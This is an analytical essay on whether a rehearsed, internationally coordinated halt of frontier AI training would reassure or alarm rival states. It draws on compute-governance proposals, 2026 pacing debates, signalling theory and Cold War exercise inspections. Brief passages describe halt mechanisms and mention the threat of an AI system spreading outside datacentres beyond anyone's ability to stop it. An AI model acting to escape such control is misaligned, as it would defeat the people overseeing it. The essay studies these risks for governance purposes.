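# Would Rehearsing a Coordinated AI Halt Reassure or Alarm Rival States?

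## What a coordinated AI halt is, and what a rehearsal of one would involve

In a coordinated AI halt, several states would, by agreement and at about the same time, stop training AI systems above a set threshold of computing power. No group of states has carried one out. Researchers have published several designs, mostly because they fear that companies will build systems nobody can control. The designs call for joint action because a country that stopped alone would soon lose its lead. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up.

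A drill, or rehearsal, is a planned practice of such a halt. The reason to hold one is that people who have a means of stopping something may not use it. In *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how societies interrupt dangerous systems, Perez (2026) describes a man who fell and got caught in a Massachusetts escalator in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them.

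A rival state (one that competes with the organisers in AI and does not trust their intentions) could see an AI halt drill as evidence that the organisers are ready to restrain themselves, or equally as practice for stopping the rival. Its interpretation would depend a good deal on what the organisers do and how much of it outsiders can see.

### What a halt would stop

Training gives an AI model its abilities. Computers repeatedly adjust the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to improve its outputs. Developers first train a model on very large datasets (pre-training) and then train it further for particular skills and conduct (post-training). Running the finished model to answer questions or do work is a separate activity called inference. Frontier training means training the most capable models of the day.

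A run is usually measured in FLOP, the number of floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic, that it takes. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computing used for top models grew 1.5 billion times in fourteen years.

Such runs are hard to hide because training a large model in a useful time takes thousands of expensive chips. One Nvidia H100, the chip that Scher and colleagues use as their unit, performs about 989 trillion operations a second. Sixteen of them running at full speed would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP (a 1 followed by 24 zeros), the level above which the draft agreement bans training. Ten thousand running at half speed would need a little over two days. That many chips need very fast links and buildings that draw a lot of electricity and give off a lot of heat. Governments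 can look for such buildings with satellites, thermal imaging and power data.

It is harder to tell what the chips are doing, because a busy datacentre may be training a new model or serving an old one. Scher and colleagues think that robust checks of chip use will probably need inspectors with physical access. Most halts would leave inference running. The draft agreement aims to keep today's AI applications available, and *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) would extend a halt to inference mainly where developers have already trained something dangerous. An outside state would therefore be looking for a change in how the chips are used, in datacentres that may still be running.

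### Three designs

Al Ramiah and colleagues call their design a "Compute Pause Button". They identify chokepoints in chip fabrication, distribution and users' access to hardware, where the few parties in control can stop everyone else. Some controls would be built into the chips themselves, such as a cap on FLOP. Registries would track chips and buyers, and export controls and production quotas would give the system legal force. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare the arrangement to a tax system, in which a code sets the rules, employers withhold the money and auditors check afterwards. They concede that some of the mechanisms, especially the hardware ones, are not ready.

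Barnett and colleagues list the separate abilities a halt could draw on and grade how ready each one is. Tracking chip shipments, inspecting datacentres and restricting what a datacentre can do all get "high", which means they face no technological hurdle. Controls built into chips get "low", the grade for abilities without even a working prototype. Most of the plans the paper compares rely on at least one ability graded "low".

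The most complete design is the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, which includes articles, definitions and commentary. It prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Further training of existing models is capped at 10²³ FLOP. Any cluster larger than sixteen H100s (about $500,000 in 2025) would have to be housed in a monitored facility. According to the paper, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the ban would apply well below the current frontier.

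The draft also restricts research, because better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by roughly a factor of three each year. After two years, a model of the same ability would need about a ninth as much computing, so a ban on only large training runs would gradually stop working. A drill lasting a few days can test the rules about chips, but it can hardly test a research ban meant to hold for years, possibly decades.

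### From trigger to restart

Al Ramiah and colleagues favour a computing threshold as the trigger for a halt (they mention 10²⁵ FLOP, a ceiling that regulatory proposals often cite), because authorities can measure computing early, whereas tests for dangerous capabilities miss the failures that nobody thought to test for. Barnett and colleagues also plan for a worse case, "Last-minute Wake-up", in which governments do little until AI has caused substantial harm, then try to stop everything in a hurry. A drill for such an emergency would make officials decide on little evidence, which is closer to what they would need to practise than the mostly procedural drill for a threshold.

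Under the draft agreement, an Executive Council then decides. The Council at first has two members, the United States and China, and takes its proactive decisions by consensus. If delay would be a security risk, the Director-General of the agreement's technical body may change the thresholds immediately, but the change lasts only thirty days unless the Council approves it. An emergency tightening could therefore lapse because one government withheld its consent.

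The next step is to tell other states what will stop, at what hour and for how long. Notice matters more here than in most emergencies because each party wants to know that the others are stopping too. The law gives little guidance on coordinating a halt. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding requirements to stop in only seven. None of the forty fully specified how to coordinate an interruption or when operation may resume.

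Each government must then order its own companies to comply. The United States has one partial precedent. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department, using export-control powers, told Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored access in stages, ending with a global return on 1 July, after training a new safeguard against the weakness the government had pointed to. The episode involved one government and models already in use, so it is weak evidence about an international halt of training. But it shows that an order can stop far more than its text requires when a company cannot carry it out narrowly, and a drill could reveal such problems at little expense.

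Stopping the runs is probably the easiest step. Developers routinely save copies of a model during training, so in principle they can stop a run and pick it up again later. Barnett and colleagues consider a shutdown relatively straightforward, technically, as long as the AI systems in question stay inside datacentres. (A system that had spread to ordinary computers would be another matter, and they are unsure that anyone could stop it at all.)

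Distrust makes the next step, checking, difficult. Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding chips. They propose combining on-site inspectors with each side's own intelligence from satellites, supply-chain records, power monitoring, interviews and whistleblowers.

The last step is the restart. The draft suggests demanding conditions for restarting after a real halt, including a research field with a years-long record of solving problems in alignment (making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend). In a drill, the organisers would set the restart time in advance, and outsiders would partly have to trust them to keep to it.

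### Pacing, and where things stand in December 2026

Public debate in 2026 has focused on pacing, which means deliberately slowing frontier AI development without stopping it. In July more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a short letter warning that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace progress deliberately (quoted in Fortune, 2026). The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop those tools. The letter does not call for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thezvi reads it as a request to prepare mechanisms for later without changing the speed of development now.

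In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out a three-step plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Companies would first give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's. Companies in democracies would then agree, with government support, on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as verification allows. The essay states that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". A reader in Beijing would notice Amodei's condition that no slowdown may let China overtake the United States and its allies. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports this condition, along with his support for limits on the sale of advanced chips to China.

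Amodei (2026) is more explicit in the sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published at the end of November. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He proposes legislation on risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves AI, and pacing itself. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that this could include a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop its successor. Anthropic had by then delayed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks. Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to outlaw superintelligent AI, replied that slowing down was not enough.

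The American government has so far chosen voluntary measures. On 29 September, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Business Standard's *US AI accord* lists its four layers: technical controls inside each company, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The accord names no common auditor or testing method. None of the layers is a power to stop training, either alone or jointly with another country.

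Officials met the signatories on 3 December to set deadlines. According to CNA (2026), the companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form the internal team, hire the auditor, and announce a process for controls that keep models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027.

So a government that rehearsed a halt this winter would be rehearsing something its own leading companies have not agreed to and the best-known advocate of pacing rejects. That need not make the drill a bad idea. Fist and Khan argue in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* for cheap preparatory steps now, in case governments later need to slow AI down, and one could defend a modest drill on the same grounds. But if the organisers do not intend to halt their own companies, a suspicious rival could fairly ask whose companies they are practising to halt.

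### Four ways to rehearse a halt

Organisers could practise a halt at different levels of seriousness. In a tabletop exercise, officials talk through a scenario without stopping any computers. In a test of the notification channel, governments send each other practice messages and time the replies, perhaps over the incident hotline that Washington and Beijing are setting up. In a test of legal and company procedures, ministries draft and issue mock orders, and companies show that they can identify the training runs an order covers and reach the staff able to stop them. In a live drill, companies stop real training runs for a short, agreed time.

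| Kind of drill | What an outside state could observe | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Tabletop exercise | The announcement, the list of participants, any published summary | Whether leaders would give the order in earnest |
| Test of the notification channel | The message and the speed of the reply, if it is on the channel; otherwise little or nothing | What each government would do after the message |
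| Test of legal and company procedures | New legal texts, official statements, perhaps company reports | Which runs and sites the orders cover, and whether companies would obey a real one |
| Live drill | A fall in power use and heat at known datacentres, if the chips go idle; with inspectors on site, the work the chips are doing | Chips at undeclared sites; without inspectors, whether the chips merely switched to other work |

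The table helps in judging whether a drill can serve as a confidence-building measure, which is a step, such as advance notice or observation, that lets states check that an activity is not a threat. Scher and colleagues begin their staged plan with such measures, well before any ban. A tabletop exercise among allies, announced in a press release, gives a rival almost nothing to check. A live drill gives it something, but still leaves a lot of room for suspicion if there are no inspectors.

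As of early December 2026, no government appears to have held or proposed an international drill of an AI halt. The nearest thing is a plan by the G7, the group of seven large advanced economies. The News International's *G7 finance leaders agree to simulate AI cyberattacks after IMF warning* describes tabletop exercises in which finance ministries and central banks would respond to AI-driven attacks on the financial system. EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026) reported no date for them as of mid-October. The exercises rehearse defence against an attack and would not stop anyone's AI programme, so the reaction of China, which is not a G7 member, would be weak evidence of how it would react to a halt drill.

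Organisations outside government have practised more, but only in tabletop exercises. RAND's *Infinite Potential* draws on 26 games that the American research institute ran between June 2025 and February 2026, in which players responded to scenarios where AI had advanced faster than governance. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*, citing Axios, reports that AI companies have been working through their own catastrophe scenarios. None of these exercises involved states practising a joint halt in front of a rival. Evidence on how rivals would react has to come from other fields, chiefly military exercises, the interception of weapons shipments and arms inspections, and what is rehearsed in each differs from an AI halt in important ways.

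### Reassurance and alarm

The claim that a drill would reassure rests on these premises:

1. Stopping one's own training costs something, in idle chips and lost time.
2. A government set on winning at any price would be reluctant to pay that cost, or to build procedures that could one day stop its own companies.
3. With advance notice and observers, a rival can check that the organisers did what they said they would.

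A rival that watches such a drill therefore has some reason to think the organisers are less dangerous than it feared. The first premise holds only for a live drill, because talking through a scenario requires the organisers to give up almost nothing. The third premise fails if the organisers keep the rival out.

The claim that a drill would alarm starts from the same procedures:

1. The abilities that let governments halt their own training, such as finding chips, controlling their supply and inspecting datacentres, also help them halt someone else's.
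2. A drill shows that the organisers have these abilities, and it reveals something about where they would press.
3. Governments seldom rehearse what they never expect to use, so a drill is a warning that a real halt may be coming.
4. A state that is behind when a halt takes effect may have to stay behind.

On this view, it makes sense for the rival to hide chips, build a supply that nobody else controls, or train faster while it still can. The designs themselves support the first premise. Barnett and colleagues compare the technical needs of several plans, and one in which states deter each other by threatening sabotage uses many of the same abilities as the cooperative plans. The draft agreement would deny every state outside it AI chips that could lead to superintelligence, and if sanctions failed, members could then disrupt an outsider's AI development.

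## How a rival state decides what a rehearsal means

A rival that watched a live drill would see the same idle datacentres whether the organisers were preparing to restrain themselves or to restrain it. It would have to infer their intentions from what they did and what they gave up to do it. Political scientists have studied this kind of inference since the Cold War, mostly with fleets and missiles in mind. Most of their reasoning also applies to stopping a training run, because it concerns what one distrustful government can conclude from another's conduct.

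### The security dilemma

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) defines the security dilemma as a situation in which the steps a state takes to make itself safer often leave other states less safe. One of his examples is the British navy. Britain needed a large fleet to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a fleet could raid coasts, cut off trade and isolate colonies. The Germans knew that their trade and colonies were exposed, whatever the British intended.

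The tools for a halt could also be used against a rival, so a government that acquires them to control its own companies may alarm that rival without meaning to.

Jervis explains why states that want the same thing may still fail to get it with a story from Rousseau, the Stag Hunt. A group of hunters can trap a stag, which feeds everyone well, but only if all of them stay at their posts. Any of them can leave and catch a rabbit. A hunter who suspects that someone else is about to leave does better to go after a rabbit too, although he would have preferred the stag. For states that fear uncontrolled AI more than they want to win, a halt is a hunt of this kind. (A state that would rather win is playing a harsher game, the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which it does best to keep training whatever the others do, at least if the game happens only once.)

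Jervis argues that the strongest driver of the security dilemma is the fear of keeping to a bargain while the other side breaks it. States that could survive a betrayal can wait and see. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was protected by the sea and worried little about disturbances on the Continent, while Austria had strong neighbours on all sides and felt it had to react early. A state that expected to catch up quickly after a broken halt would be in roughly Britain's position, while one that expected to stay behind permanently would be in Austria's and would be alarmed by small signs of betrayal.

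The security dilemma is much milder when states can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Jervis's clearest case of a defensive weapon is a fort, which can't advance into anyone's territory. Heavy mobile artillery, which is useful for breaking forts, is close to the offensive extreme. By this test, an order that a government can give only to its own companies is like a fort, and a power to cut off other countries' chips is more like artillery. A drill confined to domestic orders should therefore alarm a rival less.

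The test has limits. The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga, whom Jervis quotes, said a weapon is offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". Aggressors also build defenses. In 1936, the German foreign minister expected the countries of Central Europe to rethink their foreign policies once fortifications had closed Germany's western border. Similarly, a government that had shown it could stop its own companies on command would be in a better position to demand that others do the same.

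### Threats and concessions

A drill could provoke a rival by looking like a threat, or encourage it by looking like weakness. *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a course note from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, describes both possibilities, drawing on a 1976 book by Jervis.

In the spiral model, one state punishes another, expecting it to behave better. The other state grows angry or frightened and behaves worse, so the first concludes that it was too mild and punishes harder. In the deterrence model, the mistake is to make a concession. The state that receives the concession believes its own threats produced it, so it makes more threats and may not believe the other side's eventual warnings.

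Suppose the United States and its allies held a drill without China. If China took it as a threat and began to hide chips, the United States could take the hiding as proof of bad intentions and tighten its controls, starting a spiral. If China decided instead that the United States was frightened of its own technology, it might wait for further concessions. According to the course note, conceding is riskier when the other state is strong, when it is an aggressor and knows it, and when the concession helps it take more later. Conceding a lead in AI would plausibly meet the last condition, since better models help build their successors. But a stop of about a day gives up very little of a lead, so the spiral looks like the greater danger for a short drill. The deterrence model would matter more for a long pause by one side.

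States in a spiral have trouble noticing it. At the Senate hearings on the NATO treaty in 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed that only a nation planning aggression had cause to fear the treaty, and quoted the Bible's line that "The guilty flee when no man pursueth." Senator Tom Connally compared the treaty to a law against burglary, which worries only burglars. Jervis uses the exchange to show how a state sure of its own good intentions can treat any objection as an admission of hostile intent. The organisers of a drill would make the same mistake if they announced that only a reckless country could object to it.

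A government that understands the security dilemma can still misjudge a rival. Jervis thinks British leaders in the 1930s were too ready to see Hitler as a man with limited grievances, partly because of their views about the causes of the First World War.

### Sunk costs and tied hands

Every government will call its drill peaceful, so a rival learns almost nothing from the description. It can learn more from a costly signal, which is an act that a state with hostile aims would find more expensive or risky than a peaceful state would. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two ways leaders make signals costly. They can sink costs by spending money at the outset, for example on mobilising troops, or they can tie their hands by putting themselves in a position where backing down later will hurt them. Leaders usually tie their hands by making a public promise,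 so that their own voters will punish them for breaking it. Fearon calls the harm this punishment does to the leader an audience cost.

A live drill sinks costs, because the day of computing lost while chips sit idle can't be recovered. A law obliging the government to halt training above a threshold would tie its hands. A tabletop exercise does little of either. Treaties and international bodies can do both, and Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, describes how scholars used Fearon's distinction between sinking costs and tying hands to separate institutions that work as signals from those that work as commitments.

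In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, but that result depends on keeping the two kinds separate. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, points out that real mobilisation both costs money and raises the chance of winning a war, and shows that bluffing becomes possible once a model includes both effects. A live drill similarly uses the organisers' resources and makes them better at carrying out a halt, possibly against others.

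Fearon's argument is also hard to apply here because the leaders he describes want to show how much they care about an issue, while the organisers of a drill need to show that they would keep their side of a bargain. Spending money is poor evidence of that, because a government that planned to exploit a halt by training in secret while others stopped would also want to be trusted, and might pay more for that trust than an honest government would.

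The political scientist Andrew Kydd modeled this problem with two states that would like to cooperate but fear that the other is untrustworthy. In the model, trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for the sake of cooperation. A signal is reassuring when it exposes its sender to a risk that an untrustworthy state would rather avoid.

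In *Signaling under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) used laboratory experiments to test Kydd's model against offensive realism, the view that states must assume the worst about each other and so end up in conflict even when neither is hostile. The players' behaviour strongly supported the direction of the effects the model predicts, with a caveat about how often they cooperated. This is some evidence that people can learn from costly signals even when they start out suspicious. But a government deciding whether to halt its AI programme might think it was risking a great deal, unlike laboratory players, who risk little by trusting the wrong person.

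### When a drill counts as evidence

So a drill reassures only if a state that meant to exploit a halt would be less willing to hold it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes this condition exact. In terms of odds:

odds of sincerity after the drill = odds before the drill × (chance that sincere organisers would hold it ÷ chance that exploiters would hold it)

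The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. The drill makes the rival more trusting if this ratio is above 1 and less trusting if it is below 1.

The numbers in this example are invented. A rival thinks there is a 40% chance that the organisers are sincere, so the odds are 40 to 60, or about 0.67. The table compares three drills that differ in how attractive they are to exploiters.

| Sincere organisers would hold it | Exploiters would hold it | Likelihood ratio | Belief after the drill | Belief if no drill takes place |
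|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 1.2 | 44% | 35% |
| 60% | 15% | 4 | 73% | 24% |
| 30% | 60% | 0.5 | 25% | 54% |

A tabletop exercise among friends probably belongs in the first row, since exploiters could hold one nearly as easily as anyone else. A drill in which the organisers mainly practised cutting off other countries' chip supplies might belong in the third, because that practice would be more useful to governments that intended to stop others than to governments that intended to stop themselves.

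The last column matters to organisers who are considering announcing a drill. When a drill would be strong evidence of sincerity, a rival that expects it and sees none has reason to doubt that sincerity. In the second row, the rival's probability of sincerity would drop from 40% to 24%. Cancelling a drill that would have been strong evidence could therefore do more harm than cancelling a weak one.

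The more a rival would lose by joining a false halt, the more confident it must be that the halt is sincere. This loss is the exploitation that states fear in Jervis's account. Suppose that joining a sincere halt would gain the rival one unit of whatever it values, and that joining a false one would lose it one unit. It should join if it thinks the halt is more likely sincere than not, and the drill in the second row would be enough. If joining a false halt would lose it three units, it must be more than 75% confident, and the same drill falls just short.

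Later drills add less evidence than the first, because an exploiter that had held the first would very likely hold the others too. Five drills with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 each would raise the belief from 40% to 62% if they were independent evidence. But the ratio would move towards 1 after the first or second drill, so the actual increase would be smaller.

### What a live drill would cost

A rough calculation helps to judge whether a live drill is a serious sacrifice. Suppose 100,000 accelerators (the specialised chips used for AI) stop for 24 hours, and an hour of one chip's time is worth $2.50. The organisers forgo 2.4 million chip-hours, worth about $6 million. One day is about 1% of a 90-day training run.

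The assumed price is a little low for late 2026. In mid-October the Nvidia H100, a chip first sold in 2022, rented for $2.74 an hour in completed deals and had a median advertised price of $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At $2.74, the drill would cost $6.6 million. Newer chips cost more. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* gives $7.19 an hour for Nvidia's B300 in late November, which would bring the total to about $17 million. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) uses a different measure and puts the B300 much higher, at $10.85, but even at that price the day would cost $26 million.

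Leading AI companies could easily pay that. *The Great GPU Shortage* (SemiAnalysis, 2026) put Anthropic's annualised revenue at over $25 billion in the spring of 2026. Reuters, citing a single source, reported in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (August 2026) that the figure had passed $65 billion by the end of July, or about $178 million a day. At that rate, the $6 million drill would equal about fifty minutes of revenue, and the $26 million one about three and a half hours.

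Rental prices may even overstate how much money a company would lose by pausing training for a day. SemiAnalysis found almost no spare chips to rent in early 2026, so the company could probably use its chips to serve customers and recover much of the money. It would still lose a day, which is about half of one per cent of the six-month American lead that Scher and colleagues estimate. Anthropic's recent pre-training delay lasted more than forty days, and its purpose was not to impress a rival government.

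A one-day drill disrupts too little work for a rival to tell sincere organisers from exploiters by the disruption alone. A longer drill would disrupt more, but it would do so for both kinds of organiser, and an exploiter that expected to gain a decisive lead from a false halt would accept the longer disruption too. Organisers could do more to show they are sincere by letting the rival pick the day within an agreed period. Exploiters would then find it harder to finish an important training run first and stop when little was under way.

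### Opening one's own sites

Inspection raises the likelihood ratio more directly, because it costs an exploiter more than it costs a sincere organiser. Suppose (the figures are again invented) that being trusted is worth $1 billion to either kind of organiser. Both would pay $6 million for a drill, so the rival would learn nothing from seeing one. Now suppose that the drill includes inspectors from the rival state, and that letting them in costs either kind of organiser $200 million in lost trade secrets. The sincere organiser still accepts, because the trust is worth more than the secrets. The exploiter is also hiding a training run, which the inspectors have a 50% chance of finding, and discovery would cost it $2 billion. Its expected cost is $1.2 billion, more than the trust is worth, so it refuses.

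If the chance of discovery is only 10%, the exploiter's expected cost falls to $400 million and it accepts as well. The result depends on how likely inspectors are to find what a cheat would hide. A visit to one well-known datacentre during an announced drill would mostly show that this datacentre was idle. Inspectors who could choose their sites, check chip shipment records and return at short notice would be harder to fool. The technology for such inspections exists, so the main obstacle is getting governments to agree to them.

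Jervis argues that even a perfect inspection system can't guarantee that the other side won't become aggressive later, but it relieves immediate worries and gives some warning of later dangers. He also sees value in splitting one large bargain into a series of small ones, because each side risks little at each step and can see whether the other has kept its word. A short drill with inspectors could be one of those steps. States have long admitted observers to each other's military exercises, and that experience is a better test of the idea than theory.

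Letting inspectors in would also put honest organisers at risk, because it would show a competitor how their sites work and where they are vulnerable. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, argues that this problem is general. States can reveal peaceful motives without endangering themselves only when others can tell offensive from defensive forces and neither offence nor defence has the advantage. When defence has the advantage, states must make large concessions to prove good intentions, because even aggressors have reason to adopt defensive forces. If Montgomery is right, a drill that involved little risk or sacrifice would rarely persuade anyone, and organisers who wanted to be believed would have to give up something they valued.

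The organisers could also make a false halt less dangerous for the rival. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, some American analysts argued that both sides would gain if the Soviet Union protected its missiles better, because a less vulnerable opponent has less reason to panic. The AI equivalent might be an explicit right to resume training immediately if inspectors found a violation or the other side refused to let them in. This right would lower the 75% threshold in the earlier example without requiring the rival to trust the organisers more, but it would also make a real halt easier to abandon.

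### Fixed beliefs, mixed audiences and new governments

All of this assumes that a rival revises its beliefs when it gets new evidence, which it may not do. Jervis argues in *Hypotheses on Misperception* that people tend to fit what they see to what they already think. A government convinced that the organisers are hostile can explain a drill that requires large sacrifices as a trick, and one that requires few as an insult. Under Bayes' rule, if it judges that exploiters would have held the same drill, the likelihood ratio is 1 and its belief doesn't change. Even if it accepted a ratio of 4, a 1% belief that the organisers are not hostile would rise only to about 4%.

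The theory offers no way to change the mind of a rival that is completely certain, but few governments are, and beliefs about rivals do change. Jervis cites survey evidence that 36% of American military officers in the 1970s thought the Soviet Union's motives were mainly defensive. Less than twenty years earlier, officers had been divided over whether it wanted to conquer the world or merely to expand. That shift took years, so one drill in the winter of 2026–27 would probably change little. Chinese officials would also judge the drill alongside other American actions, some of which would make it less reassuring. In November, weeks before the drill would take place, Washington required permission for shipments of advanced chips to four South-East Asian countries and announced a coming crackdown on datacentres that rent restricted chips to Chinese firms, The Business Times reports.

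The organisers would be addressing allies, voters and companies as well as the rival, and what persuades one audience can undermine the message to another. To win over voters who fear losing to China, a president might say that the drill proved America could stop anyone's AI programme. To calm investors, the same government might call it a formality that cost almost nothing. Beijing would hear both statements. The first would sound like a threat, and the second would weaken the signal by suggesting that the drill had required little sacrifice. Secrecy would avoid the contradiction, but the organisers could then break their promise without a public backlash, so they would lose the means of binding themselves to it.

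Companies can sometimes make a signal more believable. *Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance* argues that when firms under strong competitive pressure make expensive changes because they expect two states to cooperate, those changes help reveal whether the leaders are sincere. If AI companies cut their chip orders after a drill, a rival would have good reason to think the companies expected a real halt. Markets do respond to AI policy. After the November restrictions, Asian datacentres that had counted on Chinese customers tried to sell their spare capacity in the United States. If a drill produced no such reaction, that would suggest the companies, which know the organisers well, did not take it seriously.

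Finally, the government that holds the drill may not be the one that has to keep the bargain. As Jervis puts it, leaders "cannot bind themselves and their successors to the same path". Suppose that after the strong drill in the table, a rival thinks the organisers are 73% likely to be sincere, but sees only an 80% chance that a sincere government will still be sincere when the real halt comes. Its confidence in the halt is then about 58%, ignoring the chance that an insincere government improves. Binding law would help, but Perez found little of it. Even a rival that trusted the present organisers could reasonably worry that a later government with worse intentions would inherit the chip records, trained staff and tested procedures. Continuing inspections would give the rival a chance to notice such a change in time.

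## Notified military exercises as a source of confidence

An army preparing for a large exercise moves units out of barracks, issues fuel and gathers tanks in one place, just as it would before an attack. In Cold War Europe, a government could therefore mistake a neighbour's exercise for an attack, and an attacker could use an exercise as cover. From 1975, the states of both alliances tried to reduce these dangers by announcing large exercises in advance and, later, by letting foreign officers inspect them. Although these exercises were rehearsals for war, they are probably the best-documented case of rival states using rehearsals to reassure each other.

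Giving notice of a military exercise was a credible signal of peaceful intent because a state that only wanted to train lost little by it, while a state planning a surprise attack risked exposure. The attacker had to either announce its preparations, which would bring foreign officers to watch them, or gather its troops unannounced, which would itself warn other states. *Accord at Stockholm*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, explained that under the rules adopted in 1986, no state could mass forces without facing prompt accountability and mandatory inspection.

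### Helsinki, Stockholm and Vienna

*The Helsinki Final Act* of the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (1975), signed by the United States, Canada and every European country except Albania, set the first rules. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference* (1986), the signatories promised 21 days' notice of manoeuvres involving more than 25,000 troops. On Soviet territory, the promise covered only a strip 250 kilometres deep along the European borders. Inviting observers was voluntary, nobody had a right to inspect, and the commitment was political, not legal.

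In a secret cable published by Unredacted (2014), American officials judged that Moscow would have preferred to keep specific military measures off the agenda altogether. They also predicted that if the West pressed for more notice and observation, Moscow might reply that a sincere West would move on to something concrete, such as a pledge not to use nuclear weapons first. China could respond to a halt drill in much the same way, by saying that sincere organisers would lift their chip controls.

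The Stockholm conference, which opened in January 1984, turned the Helsinki promises into obligations. NATO tabled six measures within a week. The delegates then spent most of the next eighteen months arguing over whether to adopt such measures or, as the Soviet side preferred, general declarations. They reached agreement on 22 September 1986, having stopped the conference clock on the 19th to stay within their deadline. Later revisions lowered the thresholds and added an annual exchange of data on forces, along with visits to check it. The revision of 2011, the OSCE's *Vienna Document 2011*, ended eleven years of deadlock over updates. (The OSCE is the organisation that grew out of the Helsinki conference.)

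| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 | Vienna, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice period | 21 days | 42 days | 42 days |
| Size at which a land exercise requires notice | More than 25,000 troops | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | 9,000 troops or 250 tanks, among other counts |
| Observers | Voluntary | Compulsory from 17,000 troops | Compulsory from 13,000 troops, among other counts |
| Annual calendar of exercises | None | Compulsory | Compulsory |
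| Inspection on request | None | Up to three a year in each country, with no right of refusal | Up to three a year in each country, plus visits to check declared forces |

Under the Stockholm rules, states could not hold exercises of more than 40,000 troops unless they had listed them in the calendar by 15 November of the previous year. For exercises of more than 75,000 troops, states had to give notice a year before that.

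The biggest change was the right to inspect. A state that doubted another's compliance could name an area and send up to four inspectors. The host had to reply within 24 hours and let them in within 36 hours of the request, and it could not delay the inspection by disputing the reasons for it. The inspectors then had 48 hours to inspect the area by land or air, using their own cameras and binoculars, but restricted sites stayed closed to them. Their report went to all 35 states. Soviet leaders had long maintained, according to the Arms Control Association, that on-site inspection was suitable for monitoring disarmament but not armament, yet in September 1986 they accepted inspection of forces that nobody had agreed to reduce.

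### The inspection near Minsk

The United States first used the right to inspect an exercise on 28–30 August 1987, north-east of Minsk, according to the yearbook of the peace research institute SIPRI (1988). The Soviet authorities had announced an exercise of 15,000 men, enough to require notice but too few to require observers. American intelligence suspected the real number was higher because parts of a tank division and a motorised rifle division were taking part.

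The Los Angeles Times' *Stockholm Accord Permits Each Side to View Maneuvers* (1987) reports that the American military attaché's office in Moscow made the request and the Soviet authorities agreed almost at once. An American military plane brought four officers from Frankfurt, picking up a Soviet navigator on the way. For two days they toured about twenty square miles in Soviet jeeps and helicopters. They did not enter any headquarters or command post and saw no communications units, but they saw enough to conclude that the exercise was no bigger than the Soviets had said.

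The Americans only needed to know roughly how many men were in the field, which four people could find out outdoors in two days. They had chosen the place and time, so the Soviets had little chance to stage anything. Before the end of the year, Britain had inspected an exercise in East Germany, the Soviet Union had carried out inspections in Turkey and West Germany, and East Germany had carried out one in West Germany.

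A West German officer told the Los Angeles Times that NATO had not learned much about Warsaw Pact forces from the visits and had not expected to. More important to him, the other side had kept to the terms "with no hitches and no arguments". A halt drill could produce similar evidence of whether a government keeps its promises, even if observers learned nothing new about its AI models.

### Did the rules build confidence or record a thaw?

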